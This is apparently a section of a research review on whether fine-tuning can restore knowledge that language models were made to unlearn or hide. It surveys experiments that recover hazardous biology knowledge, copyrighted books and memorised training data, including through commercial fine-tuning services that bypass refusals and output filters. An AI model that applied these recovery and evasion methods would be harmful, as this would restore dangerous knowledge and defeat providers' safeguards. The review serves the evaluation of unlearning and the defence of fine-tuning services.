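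In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that further training can bring back knowledge a language model has unlearned, which they called benign relearning. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on public medical articles led it to produce harmful knowledge about bioweapons, and fine-tuning on general encyclopaedia text about Harry Potter brought back passages from the novels word for word.

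Fine-tuning data may not need to be related to the unlearned knowledge to bring it back. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers unlearned a set of news articles from a model, then fine-tuned it on a general instruction dataset to repair its weakened ability to answer questions. The dataset was unlikely to contain the articles, but the model's score for knowledge of the unlearned news rose from 40.2 to 58.1. Some of that gain could reflect better question-answering in general, but the score on news the model was supposed to keep rose only from 51.6 to 53.8, so the fine-tuning had mostly restored the unlearned knowledge.

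*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on the same kind of gradient overlap. Training on related text may affect outputs that contain the knowledge more strongly than outputs that avoid it. However, the theory covers only knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, whereas the hazardous knowledge that most concerns providers comes from pretraining.

### Sentence form and topic

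The medical articles and the Harry Potter text suggest that topic determines which data is risky. BLUR, a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, supported this view by comparing data of high, medium and low relevance. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute it in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, arguing that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic.

Yoon and colleagues first object that BLUR's datasets differed in size and each model trained on its whole dataset once, so larger datasets produced more updates. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best score each reached, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text raised the score about as much as passages about Harry himself. However, the score counts wording shared with the original model's answers, so some of the rise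 may come from the model writing normal sentences again rather than recovering knowledge.

Their main experiment separates topic from form more cleanly. They took a version of Llama-2-7B that already knew TOFU's 200 invented authors and unlearned ten of them, using gradient ascent, NPO or a third method called SCRUB. They then checked whether the model would give those authors' full names when asked for the author born in a certain place on a certain date. Before this check, they fine-tuned the model on one of two datasets:

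- The topic set asked about the same ten authors, but never for their names. It covered matters such as birthplace, genre and awards.
- The form set asked for full names in the same style, but for different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

They measured similarity of form by the number of single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one sentence into another:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

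The form set had an average similarity of 0.4513 to the questions about the unlearned names, and the topic set averaged 0.2349, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. The form set was also more similar to those questions on two other measures, both based on grammatical structure.

In one set of runs, the topic set restored no names at any point checked, up to 47 training steps. The form set restored 20% after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47. There were only about ten names to recover, so the final drop represents about one name and means little. The gap between the sets is too wide to dismiss because of the small number of names, and it appeared with all three unlearning methods.

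Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had never been trained on the ten authors. It produced none of the names with either dataset, so the unlearned model couldn't have learned them from the form set and must have retained them through the unlearning.

The repetitive answers explain this. Nearly all of them begin with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. During unlearning, the model's loss rose much more on this standard phrasing than on the names. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without further training. The phrasing had acted like the shared gate in the toy example, and training on the form set taught the model to use that phrasing again.

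TOFU is an unusually uniform dataset, and models learn its facts through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that facts added this way can be harder to bring back than facts from pretraining, so TOFU may not represent what a provider would unlearn. Yoon and colleagues therefore ran a similar test on Harry Potter, which Llama-2-7B knows from pretraining. Training on trivia questions about other fictional worlds brought back the unlearned answers, sometimes to their original quality or better. Training on a passage about Harry Potter had little effect, although the passage contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. This supports their account, but the passage was continuous prose and the test used questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether Harry Potter questions in a different style would have brought back the answers.

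In a third test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a nonsense version of a biochemistry text it had unlearned. This version kept the sentence structure but replaced the key terms with unrelated words. The model recovered almost all of the knowledge they tested, but the nonsense version still named one of the enzymes in the original, so it didn't remove the topic entirely. Together, the experiments are good evidence that training on text with a similar form can bring back knowledge even without a shared topic. They don't rule out an effect from topic, and under the gradient formula either can matter.

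For a provider of fine-tuning, one further finding is unwelcome. Adapters restored the names faster and more fully than training all the weights.

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues propose varying the forget set before unlearning. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question in several ways, which cut the form set's average similarity to the forget set from 0.4513 to 0.2241. Unlearning could no longer succeed by suppressing one standard pattern. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, training on the form set restored no names, and supplying the beginning of the answer no longer revealed them either. The model also needed fewer steps to forget and so lost less of its other knowledge. Its average score on the authors it was meant to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. Rewrites by Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, worked nearly as well.

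The remedy takes little work, but its main test favours it because the form set still used the original style of question, which the varied forget set no longer resembled. Customers upload data in many styles, and some of it may resemble the new questions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also finds that unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions in a model's activations, which later training easily restores. Changing the form of the forget set doesn't address this weakness.

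### Recovery, teaching and lost refusals

When a tuned model answers a dangerous question that its base model wouldn't, it may have recovered unlearned knowledge, but it may also have learned the answer from the customer's data or become less likely to refuse. The clearest way to tell these explanations apart is to ask what the same data would do to a model that had never learned the material.

| | Model before the job | Customer's data | Effect on a model that never knew the material |
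|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Stores the knowledge but doesn't show it | Doesn't contain the knowledge | It still can't answer |
| Teaching | May or may not store the knowledge | Contains the knowledge | It learns the answer |
| Lost refusals | Has the knowledge but declines to share it | Needn't contain the knowledge | It may stop refusing, but it can't answer |

Researchers can compare an unlearned model with one that never learned the facts by using invented facts, as Yoon and colleagues did. Deeb and Roger did the same with made-up birthdays. After training on some of the birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. For real hazardous knowledge, researchers are unlikely to have a matching model that never learned it, so they try to keep that knowledge out of the data used for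 further training. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) used Wikipedia articles with minimal overlap with the hazardous subject. Deeb and Roger removed WMDP questions that shared information with others, because learning one answer could have helped the model work out another.

Lost refusals are easy to confuse with recovered knowledge, since fine-tuning on harmless data can cause both. A multiple-choice test can help tell them apart. On WMDP, Li and colleagues take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, without having it write an answer. A model that would decline in conversation may still give the right letter the highest probability, so a low score is better evidence of unlearning than a refusal.

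Further training also undoes refusal training faster than it undoes unlearning. Yoon and colleagues trained some models to answer "I don't know", or to prefer such replies, when asked about the ten authors. These models stopped giving the names sooner than the unlearned ones did. But after a few steps of training on the form set, they gave nearly all the names again, while models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer. Unlearning had made the names harder to recover than refusal training had, even where it hadn't removed them.

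## How much unlearned knowledge returns in controlled experiments

In laboratory tests, brief further training usually restores most of the accuracy that unlearning removed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried 11 ways of recovering biology knowledge from 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Eight methods on one model

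The team applied eight unlearning methods and, for each, saved the model at eight successive stages. They also included a model released by the developers of one method, TAR.

The eight methods included gradient difference and RMU. RMU+LAT combines RMU with simulated attacks on the model's activations. RepNoise makes the activations on hazardous text resemble random noise, and representation rerouting (RR) makes them point in directions unrelated to their usual ones. PB&J projects the activations so that the model does badly on the forget set. ELM trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject, and TAR trains it against simulated fine-tuning.

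Five of the recovery attempts changed only the model's input, for example by searching for text that would raise its score on any question. The other six changed the model itself. Two disturbed its activations, one deleted its least important weights and three fine-tuned it.

To pick the best version from each method, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{(a - a') - (u - u')}{a - 0.25}$$

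Here $a$ and $a'$ are the accuracy on WMDP-Bio before and after unlearning, and $u$ and $u'$ are general ability before and after. A score of 1 means the model does no better than chance on the hazardous questions and has lost no general ability. Half of the general ability measure comes from MT-Bench, which grades written answers and so detects loss of fluency. The other half comes from two sets of exam questions. RR scored highest, at 0.96. TAR cut WMDP-Bio accuracy by 0.42 but also cut general ability by 0.38, so it scored 0.09.

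The table gives results for the selected versions. The share regained is the rise after the strongest change to the model, divided by the fall that unlearning caused.

| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | After the strongest input attack | After the strongest change to the model | Share regained | MT-Bench (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 0.13 |
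| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | All | 0.76 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 0.78 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 0.12 |

Prompts alone would have recovered little from these models, since no input attack took any of them above 39%. Fine-tuning was much more effective. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better result from training either adapters or all the weights at least matched the best input attack. So a provider that tests its unlearning only with prompts will tend to underestimate what a customer could recover by fine-tuning.

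TAR resisted relearning, but its model could barely write fluently, so no provider could sell it. Che and colleagues call the resistance unremarkable because of this poor fluency. Poor fluency doesn't fully explain the resistance, though, since the gradient difference model wrote just as badly and still returned to 67%.

### Sixteen steps, or one

Che and colleagues report that they could reverse the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. But their appendix lists four fine-tuning runs with 400 examples and up to 50 steps, so some of the recoveries in the table may have needed more than 16 steps.

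Stronger evidence comes from the shortest run, in which one training step on harmless biology papers raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. A single step on papers without the hazardous material could hardly have taught the model that much, so most of the knowledge must already have been in its weights.

Longer training also overcomes TAR. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. TAR was still at 31% after 510 steps at the gentlest training setting, but at each of the other settings it passed 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps, two to three times as many as RMU needed. Che and colleagues' longest runs stopped at 50 steps, which may be why they saw so little recovery.

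### Ruling out new learning

Four of Che and colleagues' nine fine-tuning runs used hazardous papers from the forget set, so some of the recovery in those runs could have been new learning. Deeb and Roger had designed their 2024 test to rule this out.

The researchers divided each set of independent facts, such as the years of historical events, into five groups of 157. They made the model unlearn all five groups, then retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. They presented the facts as ordinary prose during unlearning but as multiple-choice questions during retraining and testing, so a method couldn't succeed by suppressing just one format.

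Their measure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate of at least 88% for pretrained knowledge held for gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. The three sets of facts covered dates of events, school and university subjects, and WMDP questions. Deeb and Roger counted only models that had kept at least 95% of their accuracy on the material they were supposed to retain. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce that retained accuracy to 25%, retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of dates.

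The recovery rate makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it is, because it gives credit for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one 62% after retraining. The recovery rate is 89%, but after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, it is

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.25}{0.70 - 0.25} \approx 82\%$$

A model that had lost everything and merely guessed would still have a recovery rate of 36%.

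With made-up birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, the rate stayed below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so not much of the knowledge came back. The test can therefore produce a low rate when unlearning works well. RMU still did badly on the birthdays.

Deeb and Roger built a model to test the objection that retraining could miss facts suppressed one by one. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but the model still gave 82% of the others correctly, which shows that the unlearning suppressed particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general.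 Retraining brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%. This result weakens the objection, although a model built this way may not behave like one that has undergone a provider's unlearning.

The test favors anyone trying to recover the knowledge. It supplies 628 facts from the unlearned set, in the same format as the test questions, which Yoon and colleagues would expect to help. For the school and university subjects, though, the groups covered different fields, and Yoon and colleagues point out that training on fields such as chemistry brought back answers about business. Deeb and Roger also tried several training settings and reported the one that scored best on the questions they used to measure recovery. They calculate that chance could move the accuracies by up to 5.5 points. None of this is enough to explain a recovery rate of 88%.

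A more serious limitation is that the test covers separate facts, not skills. It is hard to divide the ability to write code or plan an experiment into independent pieces and retrain a model on four-fifths of them. Deeb and Roger also acknowledge that safety doesn't strictly require removing information, since making it hard enough to reach may be sufficient. This is a reasonable point for a provider that can screen uploads and test tuned models.

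### Data that is only loosely related

A customer who wants unlearned knowledge back may not have hundreds of examples of it. In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, the first version of their work on benign relearning, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the knowledge general information could restore. They used gradient ascent to unlearn hazardous material from Zephyr-7B, then trained an adapter on general paragraphs that were related to 15 of the WMDP questions but didn't answer any question directly.

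The researchers then asked the model 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and had GPT-4 grade its replies from 1 to 10. The average grade was 5.38 before unlearning, 1.67 after it and 5.2 after the further training. With more unlearning, the grade fell to 1.16 and recovered to 4.86 after further training.

Those grades depend on readability as well as knowledge, and gradient ascent had left the model writing gibberish on these subjects, so some of the rise may reflect restored fluency. But GPT-4 didn't reward fluency alone. It gave a 1 to a relearned answer that read well but was based on a misreading of the question.

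Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used generic web text, which is even less related to the unlearned subject. They unlearned WMDP material from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B with RMU and with LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to between 3% and 19%. After training on web text, all four models scored within two points of their original accuracy, which was 66% for Zephyr and 71% for Llama. In a parallel test on general biology, 100 training steps were usually enough for recovery.

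Guessing on a four-choice test would give 25%, so lost knowledge can't explain a score of 3%. The models often gave no answer. After LLMU, Llama scored 3% overall but was right on 59% of the questions it answered. Much of its recovery must therefore have come from starting to answer again, and the unlearning had barely hidden the knowledge.

Other experiments found much less recovery from unrelated data. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), training that included the forgotten examples recovered far more than training on indirect substitutes. After ten passes through data that included those examples, no method prevented recovery, and the paper's recovery score reached 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for the paper's own method. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that RMU resisted training on mathematics problems and two language tasks fairly well,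 with recovery scores of 0.32 to 0.36, against 0.53 to 0.70 for NPO. Training on data from the unlearned subject reversed the order, with scores of 0.79 for RMU and 0.69 for NPO.

These results are hard to reconcile with Doshi and Stickland's near-complete recovery of RMU models. The difference may come from the data, since web text covers many subjects and styles while mathematics problems are narrow, or from the amount of training. A provider can't assume that an unlearning method that withstands one kind of harmless fine-tuning will withstand another. In *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data restored some unlearned knowledge. In separate tests on data containing target examples, more knowledge returned when those examples made up a larger share of the data.

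Fine-tuning data can also restore unlearned knowledge when it comes from a different hazardous subject. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training on biology texts restored unlearned cybersecurity knowledge, and training on cybersecurity texts restored unlearned biology knowledge. Both harmless texts from those fields and texts from the forget set had this effect. A security company could therefore weaken a provider's biology unlearning by uploading data that contains no biology. *BLUR* (2025) similarly points out that ordinary customers could undo unlearning by accident.

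### Newer and larger models

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on four models. On each of the three models with between three and eight billion weights, further training restored about 99% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. On Llama-3.1-8B, the WMDP-Bio score fell from 70% to 33% after RMU and rose to 69% after further training.

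Some methods appeared to resist relearning only because they had ruined the model. Gradient ascent left Llama-3.1-8B at 25% on WMDP-Bio both before and after the further training, but the model's MMLU score had dropped from 66% to 27%. Anyone reporting resistance to relearning therefore also needs to report what else the model can still do. The rise during retraining is also hard to interpret when two models start from different scores, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* compares versions that have forgotten the same amount.

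The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, was four times the size of Llama-3.1-8B, but there was almost nothing to recover. It originally scored 82% on WMDP-Bio, and ten of the 12 unlearning methods left it at about 83%. Another method reduced its scores on both WMDP-Bio and MMLU to the level of guessing. Only a variant of RMU had a moderate effect, lowering WMDP-Bio to 75%, and further training then restored all the accuracy it had removed across biology and cybersecurity. The results suggest that unlearning settings may not carry over from small models to large ones, but with so little unlearned, they don't show whether successful unlearning of a large model would be easier or harder to reverse.

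Most other recent tests also used models with fewer than ten billion weights. In one test in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero, and further training brought it back to 78.2%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* still relies on Deeb and Roger's test, with three models of eight or nine billion weights. McKinney and colleagues' newer method doesn't withstand training of all the weights either, although the provider can reapply it. Developers of larger models could run such tests, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model known to have been released with results from adversarial fine-tuning done beforehand.

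### From the laboratory to a fine-tuning endpoint

The researchers in these experiments had the model weights, could use any training method and worked without oversight. Customers of a fine-tuning service work under different conditions, and only some of these protect the provider.

| Condition | Laboratory | Fine-tuning endpoint | Who benefits from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Often a few hundred examples | Up to 512 megabytes on Azure, or a million examples on Google's service | Customer |
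| Training steps | 1 to 50 in Che and colleagues' runs | Hundreds in an ordinary job | Customer |
| Weights trained | All of them, or an adapter | An adapter on Azure | Provider, slightly |
| Screening | None | Checks on the data and the tuned model | Provider |
| Repeated attempts | Unrestricted | Each job costs money and leaves a record | Provider |
| Model size | Mostly 3 to 9 billion weights | Mostly undisclosed | Unknown |

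The limits on data and steps hardly constrain a customer. If a company uploads 1,000 examples and trains on them three times in batches of 16, the run takes about 188 steps, nearly four times as many as Che and colleagues' longest run. Cost is no obstacle either. Their largest datasets each had 400 texts of up to 512 tokens, or at most about 205,000 tokens. At the $25 per million tokens that OpenAI charged to fine-tune GPT-4o, one pass through one of these datasets would have cost about $5.

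Adapters offer the provider only a little protection. Hu and colleagues recovered knowledge with an adapter, and Che and colleagues used both adapters and full training. Their adapters had twice the rank of the largest size that Google's documentation offers for Gemini, if those sizes are ranks, so a smaller adapter might recover less. The one-step result comes from training all the weights. It probably wouldn't carry over to adapters, because $B$ starts at zero and so an adapter's first step can change $B$ but not $A$, which limits how the model can change. This limit matters much less over a longer job. Deeb and Roger also note that TAR's own developers found it vulnerable to methods that, like LoRA, train only a small number of weights.

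Screening makes a bigger difference, because none of the laboratory datasets had to pass a provider's checks. A check for hazardous biology could block text from the forget set, which was the most effective data for restoring knowledge in several experiments. But Che and colleagues' one-step run used harmless biology papers, and Doshi and Stickland used generic web text. A filter for dangerous content would be unlikely to reject either. The provider could still detect the recovered knowledge by testing the tuned model.

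The provider also benefits from seeing every attempt. Che and colleagues reported the most successful of 11 attacks, and Deeb and Roger reported the best of several settings. A customer searching the same way would have to pay for a series of jobs. To be sure which tuned model had recovered the most knowledge, the customer would also have to ask the models about the unlearned subject, and the provider can monitor those requests.

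A large recovery on a multiple-choice test may not give a customer much practical help. Che and colleagues also tested their models on a dual-use biology evaluation from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The models' scores on this evaluation and on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio had a moderate correlation of 0.64. But the increase in a model's WMDP-Bio score after an attack was a poor predictor of its performance on the institute's evaluation.

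Unlearning could be easier or harder to undo in a larger model. A provider with more computing power and a larger forget set than the 1,600 texts Che and colleagues used might unlearn more thoroughly, but a larger model might also store the same knowledge in more places. The experiment with Qwen3-32B does not settle either question.

No published study appears to have relearned an unlearned model through a commercial fine-tuning endpoint. Hu and colleagues describe relearning through such an endpoint, but they tested an open-weight model. Outsiders would find the experiment difficult because they would need a closed-weight model that accepts fine-tuning, confirmation that its developer had applied unlearning, and a score from before the unlearning. In 2024, Doshi and Stickland knew of no system in use that relied on either of the unlearning methods they tested. A provider could run the experiment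 on its own service.

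## What fine-tuning has brought back in commercial models

Researchers have used companies' own fine-tuning services to recover text that a model memorised in pretraining but normally doesn't reproduce, a task related to undoing unlearning. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) did this with copyrighted books. They tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which the company has since begun to close, and Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's. They also tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, on a hosted training platform. Before tuning, all three models refused direct requests for long extracts from copyrighted books.

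### From plot summary to original wording

The team picked a task that a company selling a writing assistant might choose. They split books into passages of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the models to write the passage from its summary. They then gave the tuned models summaries of passages from books not used in this training and checked how much of the original wording the models reproduced.

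The test covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors. For 15 authors, the researchers tuned the models on some of an author's books and tested them on others, for a total of 30 test books. For the other 32 authors, they tuned the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on 51 books by other writers.

Many of the 81 books are prizewinners or bestsellers. Fine-tuning tended to bring back more of a book if it had more ratings on Goodreads, a book review site (rank correlation 0.70), so it would probably bring back less of an obscure book than of most of these.

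### How to measure a returned book

Each tuned model wrote 100 versions of every passage. Liu and colleagues searched each version for runs of at least five consecutive words that also occur somewhere in the book, and marked those words in the book as covered. They left out wording that the model could have copied from the summary. The score is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{words in the book that fall in at least one matching run}}{\text{all words in the book}}$$

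Suppose a book consists of one 20-word sentence: "The ferry left at noon and nobody on the pier waved because the fog had already swallowed the far shore." One version from the model reads "The ferry left at noon and nobody spoke", which matches the first seven words. Another reads "She stayed because the fog had already thickened", which matches five later words. Together they cover 12 of the 20 words, or 60%, although the model never wrote more than seven of the book's words in a row.

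If the summary had contained the phrase "the ferry left at noon", those five words wouldn't count. The other two words of the first match would be too few to count on their own, so coverage would fall to 5 of 20 words, or 25%.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered an average of 7.36% of each book, and its longest matching run was 26 words. It followed the summaries but told the story in its own words. Some overlap is inevitable because English prose shares common phrases. To estimate how much, the team compared the tuned models' versions of one book with the text of an unrelated book and found average coverage of 11.1%.

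That makes 11% a better baseline than 7.36%. The tuned models probably match more phrases by chance because they write more like novelists than untuned GPT-4o does. Even 11% may be a little low, since a summary of the right book includes names and events that make more matches likely. A novel published after the model's training ended would give a closer comparison.

### Up to nine-tenths of a book

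Liu and colleagues report that their highest results covered 85 to 90% of a book. The table shows the five cases with the largest share of a book in long runs, and one weak result for contrast. In every case, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on Murakami's work.

| Book | Tuned model | Untuned GPT-4o's coverage | Coverage after tuning | Share of book in runs of 50 words or more | Longest run in one version |
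|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 7.9% | 91.9% | 68.9% | 394 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 9.8% | 79.2% | 43.6% | 467 words |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 9.9% | 85.9% | 43.6% | 462 words |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 85.1% | 41.6% | 445 words |
| *Sapiens* | GPT-4o | 8.5% | 68.1% | 24.1% | 327 words |
| *Portnoy's Complaint* | GPT-4o | 4.0% | 20.1% | None | 20 words |

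The models reproduced most books in much shorter passages. The three Murakami-tuned models averaged 48.5% coverage across the 51 books by other authors, but about three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of the covered words, or about 2.7% of the average book.

High coverage alone can therefore mislead. GPT-4o covered 43% of *The Love Hypothesis* but never wrote more than 17 consecutive words of it, and nobody could read those fragments in place of the novel. The long runs are much stronger evidence, because chance can't produce 400 consecutive words of a book, so the models must have retained that text in some form.

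Google's service also filtered Gemini's answers. It often returned only a notice naming the book, which lowered some of Gemini's scores. On *The Hunger Games*, Gemini's longest run was 76 words, compared with 467 for GPT-4o. Such a filter works outside the weights, so a customer's training can't remove it. But this one was incomplete, and Gemini still wrote 445 consecutive words of *Sapiens*, one of the books the filter blocked.

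### Where the wording came from

The Murakami training data contained nothing by the other 32 authors, so the models must have learned those authors' wording before fine-tuning. To check whether Murakami was a special case, the researchers repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors. Coverage of each test book differed by only about 3% from the result with Murakami, so how much of a book was recovered depended on the book and hardly at all on whose work the model was fine-tuned on.

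Copyrighted training data wasn't necessary either. The models reproduced about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* after tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels as they did after tuning on Murakami. They gained only slightly in coverage and produced almost no long runs after tuning on the same number of machine-written stories. Those stories provided the same practice at turning summaries into prose, so that practice can't explain the recovery.

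Liu and colleagues argue instead that training on familiar text reconnects a model to everything it stored at the same stage. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, and the machine-written stories were not. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because Woolf's prose also resembles Atwood's more than the machine-written stories do. Yoon and colleagues found that similarity of form can be enough to bring back unlearned facts. Fine-tuning on recent human-written novels that the models had never seen would separate the two explanations. Liu's team also ran the Woolf and machine-written comparisons on only one test book.

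Summaries that gave away more of the text didn't lead to longer copying, though the models needed a summary to start from. The researchers measured how much wording and meaning each summary shared with its passage, and compared this with the longest run the model copied. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the correlations were all close to zero.

The most direct evidence that ordinary safety training hides text without deleting it comes from Llama-3.1-405B. Meta released the model's weights from both before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, so Liu and colleagues could measure coverage of the same books at each stage. Coverage reached 92.0% in the original model, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the assistant, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning data was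 entirely in English.

A fairly small change to the weights could therefore still recover most of the text after the assistant training. In the toy example of the shared gate, this corresponds to lowering the gate without changing the stored strengths. These measurements don't identify which weights hold the text or show that a more thorough method would fail to remove it.

All three commercial models also tended to retain the same books. Their scores for individual books correlated at 0.90 or higher, and they reproduced largely the same words. The developers worked independently, so the most likely reason is shared training data.

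Liu and colleagues suspect that this data included complete pirated books. Of the 81 titles, 80 appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections. The team also searched two large collections of web text for the 50 longest runs from each book, and 61% had no exact match. That figure overstates how much was missing. It fell to 26% when the team ignored capitals and punctuation, and one passage still counted as missing was on a web page in the collection, interrupted by stray formatting. A company trying to remove a book by retraining without it would therefore have to look for copies on the web as well as the book's own file.

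### Earlier results from ChatGPT

In experiments from late 2023 and early 2024, Nasr, Rando and colleagues recovered training data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, 2025). OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers assembled nine terabytes of internet text as a substitute. They counted text as memorised if a model reproduced at least 50 tokens (about 38 words) of it exactly.

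The table gives the share of 1,000 answers that contained memorised text. The researchers excluded anything that appeared in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After tuning on ordinary documents | After tuning on text already extracted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

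These are minimum figures, because the substitute collection can't have included everything OpenAI used. Tuning GPT-3.5 cost $3. For Llama-2, the team could also test the version without chat training, which produced memorised text in 9.64% of its answers. Fine-tuning had therefore recovered well under half of the memorised text that this version would produce.

Nasr and colleagues could also target particular documents. Given the start of an extract from a published book, the tuned GPT-3.5 continued it exactly for at least 50 tokens in about 4% of cases. A tuned GPT-4 reproduced parts of several *New York Times* articles. The team had to supply the opening of the original text in these tests, whereas Liu and colleagues supplied only summaries and recovered far longer passages.

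*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning could also lead GPT-4 to disclose private email addresses and comply with harmful requests.

### Hidden text is not the same as unlearned text

The companies had used refusal training, instructions to the model and output filters to stop their models from revealing memorised text. Liu and colleagues don't report that OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek had unlearned any of the books. Their results therefore show what a customer could recover through a real service with the provider's checks in place, but not how well an unlearning method would resist fine-tuning through that service.

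An unlearned book would probably be harder to bring back, as the unlearned names were in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. But Deeb and Roger recovered pretrained facts at high rates, so unlearning may not keep a book hidden for long. Neither study tested long passages, which a model may store differently from single facts.

When a developer has deliberately reduced a hosted model's knowledge, the effect of customers' fine-tuning depends on how the developer did it. If the developer filtered a subject out of the pretraining data, the weights contain little for fine-tuning to recover, although a customer could still teach the model the subject. If the developer blocks requests with a separate classifier, the model keeps all the knowledge, so the protection lasts only as long as the classifier also covers fine-tuned models. If the developer used unlearning, the outcome depends on whether the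 method removed the knowledge or suppressed it.

A developer's system card, which describes a new model's training and tests, would therefore need to name the method. Readers can't tell from a lower score on a hazardous subject whether the developer used filtering or unlearning, and calling the model "safe" on that subject doesn't even establish that it knows less. The card would also need to state whether customers can fine-tune the model and whether the developer repeated its tests after fine-tuning.

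### The books in court

US copyright law permits fair use of protected work without the owner's permission. Judges consider why someone used the work, what kind of work it is, how much of it they used and whether the use harms the original's market. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that disputes over AI mostly concern purpose and market harm.

Two California judges ruled for AI developers on training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training the Claude models on books was fair use, but he refused to excuse the copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites. According to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026), he considered the training highly transformative and noted that it hadn't produced infringing substitutes for the books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that thirteen authors had offered no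 meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market for their work. He limited his ruling to those authors and added that copying for training would often be illegal.

In the abstract of their paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Liu and colleagues write that rulings like these depended on adequate measures to prevent copying in a model's outputs. Their full legal discussion is more cautious. It says a key factor in both cases was that the authors who sued had no evidence of outputs reproducing their books. Without such evidence, the judges didn't have to decide how much copying would defeat a fair-use defence, or whether copying by a customer's fine-tuned model would count.

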